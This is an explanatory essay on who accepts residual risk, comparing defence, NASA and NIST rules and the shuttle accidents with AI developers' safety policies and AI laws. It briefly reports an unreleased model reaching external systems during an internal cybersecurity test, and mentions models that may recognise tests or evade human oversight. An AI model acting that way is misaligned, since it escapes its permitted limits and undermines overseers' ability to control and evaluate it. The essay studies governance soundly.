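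Accenture can fairly argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small nonprofit that got half its income from one developer would be far more dependent. However, the contract may matter a great deal to Accenture's AI business even if it hardly matters to the parent company, and a harsh report could still damage a partnership that earns money in other ways.

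There is good evidence that payment affects what reviewers report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

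AI developers could copy this by paying into a common fund that chose the reviewers. But some of the benefit in Gujarat probably came from the repeat measurements, which are harder to arrange for AI. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a model is likely to resist human control. Random assignment also needs a good supply of qualified reviewers, and few organisations can assess the most advanced models.

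Brundage and colleagues also propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and using standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Such a body could have checked whether QinetiQ had read the reports it signed off.

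Government funding would remove the commercial pressure, but a government may have its own reasons to want a model released, such as competition with other countries. No funding arrangement guarantees reviewers access, either. Even a publicly funded reviewer depends on the company's goodwill unless a law or binding contract gives it the right to see the evidence and publish its conclusions.

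## Who accepts residual risk in defence, spaceflight and computer security

Outside reviewers can publish what they find, but someone else has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. US weapons programmes, NASA and US government computer systems all have written rules about who makes that decision. The rules differ, partly because people disagree about who should make it.

### Four candidates

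One view is that the executive who runs a programme should accept its risks. Executives control the budget and schedule, so they can pay for a redesign or delay a launch, whereas an official without that power can only approve or refuse what others have built. Executives also answer for both accidents and delays, so they have reason to weigh one against the other. Tenable's *Security Authorization* reproduces a US government security rule that reflects this view, requiring the official who accepts a system's risk to oversee its budget or be responsible for the work it supports.

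Others would give a veto to a technical authority, a group of senior engineers outside the programme whose careers do not depend on its schedule. An executive who has promised a launch by June has a reason to believe whoever says the rocket is ready. The engineers have no such reason, and they know enough to recognise a weak argument. But a needless delay does them no harm, so they may use the veto too often.

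The case for a regulator is strongest when an accident would harm people outside the programme who gain little from it. A regulator can also hold every company to the same limit, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. The FAA, for example, licenses a commercial space launch only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 0.0001, or one casualty per 10,000 such launches. But a regulator can lack knowledge of the systems it approves, as the FAA did when it approved the 737 MAX.

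The people in danger can also accept the risk themselves. A test pilot may take a risk with her own life that nobody else has a right to impose on her, and she has the strongest reason to question a fault. US law has long left the safety of passengers on commercial spaceflights largely to their own consent. The FAA protects people on the ground, while passengers sign a statement that they understand the dangers. Individual consent can't work when a project endangers a whole city, because any one resident could stop it. Representatives have to consent for everyone, and they may not be in danger themselves.

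### US defence: a worse risk needs a more senior signature

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version as current. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. In the 2012 text, a "catastrophic" accident is one that could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A "critical" one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A "marginal" one could cost someone a day's work. The probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give the risk level:

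| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names the person who has to accept each level before the hazard exposes people, equipment or the environment:

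- For a medium or low risk, it is the programme manager.
- For a serious risk, it is an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes.
- For a high risk, it is the component acquisition executive, who is the top buying official of a service such as the Army, or the defence acquisition executive.

A user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative is a command that represents the system's users in operational use or, in a test, the command responsible for the people and equipment in danger. The representative must be at the same level as the person accepting the risk, so that a colonel doesn't have to object to a general's decision.

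If engineers rate the probability of a potentially fatal fault as remote, the programme executive officer has to accept the risk and the users have to agree. If they rate it one step lower, as improbable, the programme manager can accept the risk alone. A manager who wants to avoid seeking the extra approvals therefore has a motive to prefer the lower rating, and tests can rarely show which rating is right when the probability is near one in a million.

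The matrix also rates hazards one at a time. Suppose that a vehicle has 200 potentially fatal hazards, each with a probability just under one in a million over the vehicle's life. The probability that at least one occurs is about one in 5,000. A single hazard with that probability would be rated at least a serious risk, but the programme manager could accept all 200 separately because each falls below the threshold for serious.

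The standard treats software differently because its drafters thought nobody could estimate the probability of software failure from past data. Engineers instead use the severity of a possible accident and the software's degree of control to determine how much analysis and testing the team must do. If software could kill someone and can act without any chance for a person to intervene, the team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and test it in depth. If they leave any of this undone, they must record a high risk. The programme manager must then either fund the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk. This seems better than inventing a probability, and it makes the risk of skipping a check explicit.

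An acceptance covers only a given configuration, way of operating and environment, so one hazard may need several acceptances, according to slides on this policy published by NDIA, a US defence industry association. If accidents or new data show that a risk is higher than thought, someone has to accept it again. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a safety rule for one of its test complexes, adds a yearly review of high risks. The local commander there can accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the complex, and higher headquarters is then told within five working days.

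### NASA: one person accepts, and others have to agree

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes a single named person, not a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk. For a spacecraft this is usually the project or programme manager. Three other parties have a part in the decision:

- The technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, state whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager is entitled to accept this risk, and whether the risk is acceptable.
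- An official spokesperson for the people who will take the risk, such as astronauts, must formally consent on their behalf, as must their supervisors.
- The Administrator, who heads NASA, consents on behalf of the public.

A technical authority that disagrees must take the decision one level up through a formal dissent process. A more senior manager may still accept the risk, but the programme manager can't settle the disagreement alone. Even when everyone agrees, the programme manager must report the acceptance one level up so that someone there can track the total risk, which at least addresses the problem of 200 small risks adding up.

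The rule also covers decisions that people would not normally describe as accepting a risk, such as cancelling a promised test or relaxing a safety requirement. By letting a project pass a major milestone, a manager formally accepts all the risk that others have accepted, openly or not, up to that point.

NASA's arrangement has two weak points. First, a technical authority that calls a risk acceptable also agrees that the decision balances safety properly against cost and schedule, so its agreement isn't a judgement about safety alone. Second, everyone who consents on behalf of others works for NASA. The Administrator both consents for the public and sets how much risk human spaceflight may take. An outside regulator would separate those two jobs.

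### Computer security: permission with an end date

*Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards institute NIST, has a senior "authorising official" decide whether to accept the remaining risk of each government computer system. Other staff can help analyse the risk, but the official can't delegate the decision to accept it. The rule that Tenable reproduces also requires the official to be a federal employee, so a contractor that built a system can't approve it for the government.

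The official receives a package containing a summary, the security plans, the assessors' reports and a schedule for repairing known weaknesses. The system's owners can answer the assessors in an addendum, but they can't change the findings. When they repair something, the assessors add a new result and leave the old one in place. METR's first review of Anthropic lacked this protection.

The official then grants or refuses permission to operate, and sets any conditions and an end date. For example, an agency might get permission to run a payroll system for one year, provided that only computers inside its offices can connect to it. If the agency monitors the system well enough, the official can replace the end date with reviews at fixed intervals. A weakness that the official accepts needs no repair schedule, but it stays in the assessors' report, and staff have to keep monitoring it.

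An end date is stronger than a promise to review the decision, because the permission expires if nobody acts. The framework is weaker than NASA's process on consent. If someone steals the payroll records, the employees suffer much of the harm. The official has to consider the risk to them, and a privacy official reviews the package, but nobody has to consent on their behalf, whereas NASA requires the consent of a spokesperson for the astronauts.

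### Challenger: the people who decided did not know

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, found that NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known about problems with the joint for years.

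Engineers found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. NASA later concluded that the joint had no reliable backup seal, and a senior official waived the requirement for one. In July 1985, after worse damage, NASA's manager for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

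They also didn't know what had happened the night before. Thiokol's engineers, who knew most about the risk but had no authority to accept it, had recommended against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature in any earlier launch. The forecast was for freezing weather. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning. The company's managers then talked privately, overruled them and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Nobody told the crew, and the people with the authority to accept the risk didn't know about it.

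Each shuttle flight that returned with a damaged seal made the damage seem more tolerable, although nobody had shown why the damage should stop where it had. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this the normalisation of deviance. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The flight record could not support the managers' figure. After 24 flights without a loss, and with no other evidence, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in 26 chance of losing the shuttle on the next flight.

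NASA redesigned the joint, brought astronauts into management, and created a safety office whose head reported directly to the Administrator.

### Columbia: the same reasoning with a different part

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights.

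NASA managers had a clear warning before foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a booster. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers accepted the risk on the grounds that nothing had changed and that foam had never endangered a shuttle. NASA later launched Columbia on the same reasoning. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, called this rationale "lousy" in an email.

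Engineers who had seen film of the foam strike tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Without the pictures, the engineers could not prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The board criticised managers for expecting that proof when they should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe.

NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and control over all waivers of technical requirements. NASA created technical authorities, but under its current risk rule the programme manager still accepts the risk, and the authority can only refer the decision to a higher level.

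### Two tests of the new arrangements

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off parts of the external tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery came home safely, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. Unlike in the 1986 Challenger launch, the objection had reached the Administrator, and one named person had openly accepted a known risk.

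In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the space station. The astronauts stayed there about nine months and came home in another company's capsule. In February 2026 NASA announced that investigators had found hardware failures, leadership missteps and "cultural breakdowns", which together created risks inconsistent with the agency's safety standards for human spaceflight.

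Investigators of the failed Starliner mission described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed schedule pressure and "decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts. Roberto (2026) quotes a passage on how a "posture of risk acceptance" among leaders at NASA and Boeing divided the joint team. Aerospace America reported that NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to gain the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule with confidence. Approval by NASA's managers was therefore weaker evidence of the capsule's safety than it appeared to be.

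Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes a climate in which people ignored dissenting views. NASA also did not at first classify the flight as a mishap, which Isaacman attributed to concern for the programme's reputation. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a member of NASA's safety panel says the lack of a declaration helped to leave "risk ownership and the decision-making authority" unclear for too long, although NASA's rule requiring one accountable person had been in force for two years by then. NASA and Boeing eventually brought the capsule home empty, so nobody had to accept the risk of putting the astronauts back in it.

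### What a sound acceptance record holds

A good record lets someone who was not in the room see what the signer accepted, why, and when the acceptance stops being valid. Combining the three sets of rules with the lessons of the shuttle accidents gives this list:

- the hazard, including who could be harmed, by which version of the system, and in what conditions
- the estimated risk, and how far wrong the estimate could be
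- the evidence, and any dissent in the dissenter's own words
- the safety measures that the signer rejected, and why
- the name of the signer, and of everyone who agreed or consented
- the conditions on which the acceptance depends
- the date on which it expires
- the events that require someone to review it sooner

The following record is invented. It uses the Pentagon's matrix, with the line between "remote" and "occasional" set at a probability of one in 1,000 over the life of one aircraft.

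| Entry | Invented record for a military cargo drone |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The drone, with software version 4.2, loses its radio link, fails to return automatically, and crashes on a public road, killing someone. |
| Estimate | One in 2,000 over 2,000 flight hours. This assumes 10 lost links, a 1 in 200 chance each time that automatic return fails, and a 1 in 100 chance that the crash kills someone. |
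| Uncertainty | The 1 in 100 is a judgement from population maps and could be ten times too low. The risk is serious on the estimate and high in the worst case, so it is treated as high. |
| Evidence | 600 simulated link losses with no failure to return, which supports 1 in 200 with 95% confidence. |
| Dissent | Lead test engineer A. Brandt: "The simulations left out deliberate jamming. I would fly only on routes that avoid the road." |
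| Measures rejected | Fitting a parachute now, because it would delay flights by five months. Avoiding the road, because it would add 40 minutes to each flight. |
| Accepted by | Ruth Hallam, Army acquisition executive, 2 November 2026 |
| User representative | Gen. Thomas Verrall concurs. |
| Conditions | Cross the road only at night and only once per flight. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 or 500 flight hours, whichever comes first |
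| Review sooner if | Automatic return fails once, the software or route changes, or the link fails more than once in 100 hours. |

A reader could use this record to disagree with Hallam, arguing that avoiding the road is well worth 40 minutes or that Brandt's point about jamming makes the 600 simulations much less reassuring. The record also shows a gap in the defence rules, since nobody signs on behalf of the drivers.

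### Routine signatures and misplaced blame

Sceptics of this paperwork can point out that Mulloy's six waivers were also formal decisions. People who sign often and see no accidents may stop reading what they sign. NASA tries to limit this by stating that its rule is not meant to force every minor risk through the formal process. An organisation could also forbid renewing an acceptance merely because nothing went wrong last time, which would have ruled out the reasoning NASA managers used in late 2002. It could also count refusals. If an official has signed 200 acceptances without refusing or changing one, the staff may be filtering out the bad cases first, or the signature may have no effect, and it is worth finding out which.

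A signature can also shift the blame without changing the decision. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, describe how the operator of a system can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for behaviour they did not create and could not easily prevent. One of their examples is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, hit by an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A user representative who concurs with a risk but can't pay for a repair could end up in a similar position, which is a good argument for leaving acceptance of the risk with someone who controls the money.

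Ryan and colleagues prefer to ask who is answerable, meaning who can fairly be asked to justify what they did. Whether that person deserves blame then depends on the reasons they give. This approach suits risk acceptance well because some reasonable decisions to accept risk will still end in accidents, and officials who expect automatic blame will try to avoid signing or hide what they know. But a record of diligent work can also protect the signer in court, so an official may care more about documenting diligence than about making the system safer.

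It is hard to tell how often requiring an official to sign for a risk changes the decision, because investigators study accidents and not launches that an official quietly postponed. An organisation could still test its signers with little effort by asking them, a month later and without the file, what would make them withdraw their acceptance.

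## Who accepts residual risk at AI developers

The Pentagon's matrix specifies in advance who must sign for a given risk. AI developers have no equivalent, and each company writes its own rules, usually in a document called a frontier safety policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company itself makes the final decision.

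### Anthropic: two officers decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

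The policy identifies the officers by post rather than by name. In October 2024 the company gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone who holds both jobs helps decide whether the company's own research is safe enough to use. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two officers.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The rule is sensible, since that argument could excuse almost anything. But the requirement depends on the kind of argument, not the size of the risk, so if the two officers thought a risk was large but justified by the benefits, they could accept it without anyone else's approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer also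 decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether a marginal argument played a "major" role.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. So employees could be using a more dangerous model for weeks before the public learns why the company thought this was acceptable.

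Outside review also comes after the two officers have decided. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust look at the report. It has to commission a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, though the Trust can ask for one at any time.

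Directors can presumably overrule a chief executive by giving instructions or finding a replacement. It is less clear who controls the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as meaning that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust, which is meant to check them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

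Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, and the public version marks each redaction. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### OpenAI: an advisory group and the chief executive

Of the three companies, OpenAI most clearly separates advising on residual risk from accepting it, and most plainly identifies who accepts it. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff report on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then recommends which safeguards are needed. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the recommendation and is responsible for accepting residual risk. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and the board can reverse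 it.

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards in place during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

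In August an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and said it was rewriting its safety rules. A rule about release could not have prevented the incident, because nobody had proposed to release the model.

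The decision to accept residual risk has since moved earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, states that developers should require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes the rigor of aviation engineering hard to match. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for research, use by staff, and release. The company introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

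Requiring someone to consider the risk three times instead of once is an improvement. It also means that OpenAI needs to say who can stop a model at each stage. If a research manager can approve a model for staff use after a favourable review, the chief executive's formal authority over release covers only part of the risk.

OpenAI's framework also includes a version of the marginal argument. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Anthropic sends such an argument to its board and Trust.

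### Google DeepMind: a committee

Google DeepMind's framework centers on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company's *Frontier safety* lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest, and says the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a designated internal governance body must review and approve a documented safety case before a model can be deployed broadly. Examples of such bodies in an earlier version included an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council.

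A committee makes it harder for one executive to push a model through, but also harder to tell afterwards who accepted the risk. NASA insists that a single person accept it for this reason. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and objects that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

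| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | In-house experts | Staff who test models and safeguards | Staff who write the safety case |
| Reviews it | Other staff, and outsiders in some cases | Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | The same governance body |
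| Can overrule | Board; it and the Trust must approve if the marginal argument plays a major role | Board | No outside body |
| Recorded | Risk Report, staff feedback and decision | Test reports, recommendation and decision; safety cases since late 2026 | Safety case and approval |
| Published | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months, plus analyses of some models | Safety findings with major releases | Framework, and safety reports on major models |

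### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents or loss of control. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. Its safety chapter contains the most detailed rules on accepting risk that any government has applied to these models.

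The Code calls the central step a "systemic risk acceptance determination". For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers in advance, usually by what the model can do, and explains why a given tier would be acceptable. It then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a margin for error. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer therefore sets its own limit and judges whether the model is within it, but it must give its reasons to the EU's AI Office, which can question them.

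The Code also asks companies to divide up responsibility. A company can satisfy this part with four appointments:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run the relevant parts of the business manage the risks those parts create.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or product development.
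- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

Kaplan's two jobs would not fit the third description, though Anthropic could give the monitoring role to somebody else.

Developers that follow the Code must also have qualified independent outsiders test the model. These outsiders supply evidence but do not help decide whether to accept the risk. A developer can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Like the Pentagon's rule for software that nobody has fully tested, this requirement treats a missing check as a reason for doubt.

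A different part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Its Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable". Including the overall risk is an advantage over the Pentagon's matrix, which rates hazards one at a time. The article does not specify who should judge, although the company that provides the system is legally responsible. That company must also issue a declaration that the system complies, with the name and function of the person who signed it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

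California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and sets no limit on the risk that a developer may accept. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures this happens. It must also disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, and give California summaries of the risks from using its models in-house. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

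The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

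None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public which person accepted a catastrophic risk. The EU's declaration for high-risk systems comes closest, because a named individual vouches for compliance with all the requirements, including the one on residual risk. The Code calls for specific executives in specific roles but leaves the final acceptance to the company as a whole. OpenAI has published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal models that might evade human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation, with some practices that go beyond what the law requires.

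### Twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven developers scored 0% on that criterion. Seven scored 0% for internal audit.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company might have a capable risk officer whom its framework never mentions. The omission still matters because outsiders can't hold a company to an arrangement it hasn't described, and in California a developer's published framework is what the state can enforce.

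All three leading developers have since revised their documents or added to them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, introducing Risk Reports and plans for public outside review. In April it gave the Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its own procedures. This is part of an internal auditor's job, but the check doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions were right. OpenAI added its stage reviews, and in November it announced a pilot with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include dispute resolution and cooling-off periods for people with conflicts of interest.

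Some of the changes reduced scrutiny. Until July, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance could read the fully unredacted Risk Report. Now the company has to share it with only 200 staff. Anthropic's stated reasons are its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

The industry as a whole has made less progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. If a rule applies only to the companies most willing to write rules, it doesn't cover the companies where it matters most.

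### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research and development, because such AI could bring on every other danger faster. Models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress, which METR and Anthropic had disagreed about, would also meet it, and the company only has to *expect* the doubling, with further acceleration likely. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply models' effective size by 9 each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

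Anthropic's announcement of 10 November 2026 relied on such an expectation, together with its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three successive versions of its prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public:

- On 26 October it warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
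- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said Anthropic had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold. A sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding it was gone.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In an accompanying document, it wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

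The filing says that "we" made the determination. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on risk assessments, so they presumably made it, but the quoted text names neither. US securities law is stricter about signatures than any of the AI laws. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign such a filing, and they can be personally liable if it misleads investors. Named people therefore vouched for the sentence to potential shareholders, but they did not sign to accept a risk on behalf of anyone else.

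Using a forecast was reasonable because much of the evidence, as the filing acknowledges, comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is over. However, outsiders can't check this determination because the filing does not say which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not discuss them because of Anthropic's redactions.

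Little visible action followed. The filing said the company was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy does list what the company plans to do at the threshold: ambitious research on security, a system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, systematic alignment tests of its models, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic had already finished the last of these. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October it met its goal of matching or beating its outside bug-hunters at getting past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

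The policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation is likely in a close race that includes companies with failing grades. Anthropic may pause in other cases but hasn't promised to.

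Even the duty to commission an outside review may not apply. It covers reports on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic met the threshold through a trend rather than a particular model, it could argue that no current model is highly capable. Both promises to delay use the same definition, though the first also applies when a highly capable model is imminent. Anthropic should say how it reads the definition, because the policy's strongest commitments depend on it.

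The November decision was a public statement that a danger threshold had been passed. It included no estimate of the risk, no recorded dissent and no date for reconsidering the decision. It would be a poor record of risk acceptance by the standards of NASA or the Pentagon. It still went beyond what the law required, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could have waited for indisputable evidence.

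### May a company accept a risk to the public?

If an AI system helps someone start a pandemic, most of the victims will not have agreed to the risk. The dispute is over whether a company's leaders may accept it for them.

People who want the company to decide argue that it knows the most about the model. Its staff trained the model, watched it fail, and can see evidence that no outsider has. Models also change within weeks. A company can halt a training run the day it finds a problem, as OpenAI's pause in August suggests, while a regulator would first have to find out that something was wrong. Defenders add that a company that makes the decision can't later blame an official who approved it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without understanding its software, so its approval added little to Boeing's own assurance to the public.

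Anthropic's policy also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. This seems a better argument for common rules than for leaving each company to decide, because a regulator that stopped every developer at once would remove the problem, at least within its jurisdiction.

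The case for an outside veto starts from who gains and who loses. In an invented example, a release would earn a company $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion. Leaders who considered only the company's finances would go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was below

$10 billion / $1 trillion = 1%.

If the release would bring $20 billion in benefits to everyone, the company included, it is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below

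$20 billion / $10 trillion = 0.2%.

If the risk is between society's limit of 0.2% and the company's limit of 1%, the company expects to gain from a release that makes the world worse off. Leaders who care about more than profit may refuse anyway, but the public then depends on their character. If the total benefits were $200 billion instead, society's limit would be 2%, and a company that considered only its own finances would be too cautious.

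A regulator would be no better able than the company to show that the chance is below 0.2%, because testing can't establish such figures for a model that may recognise tests. But knowledge of the model helps only in estimating the risk, not in deciding how much risk people should bear. The FAA sets the limit on public casualties from a space launch, and the launch company does much of the work of showing that it meets the limit. Something similar could work for AI. An elected government would set the limit, the developer would present its evidence and doubts, and a regulator could refuse approval. The regulator would need expert staff and access to what the company knows, or it would repeat the FAA's mistake.

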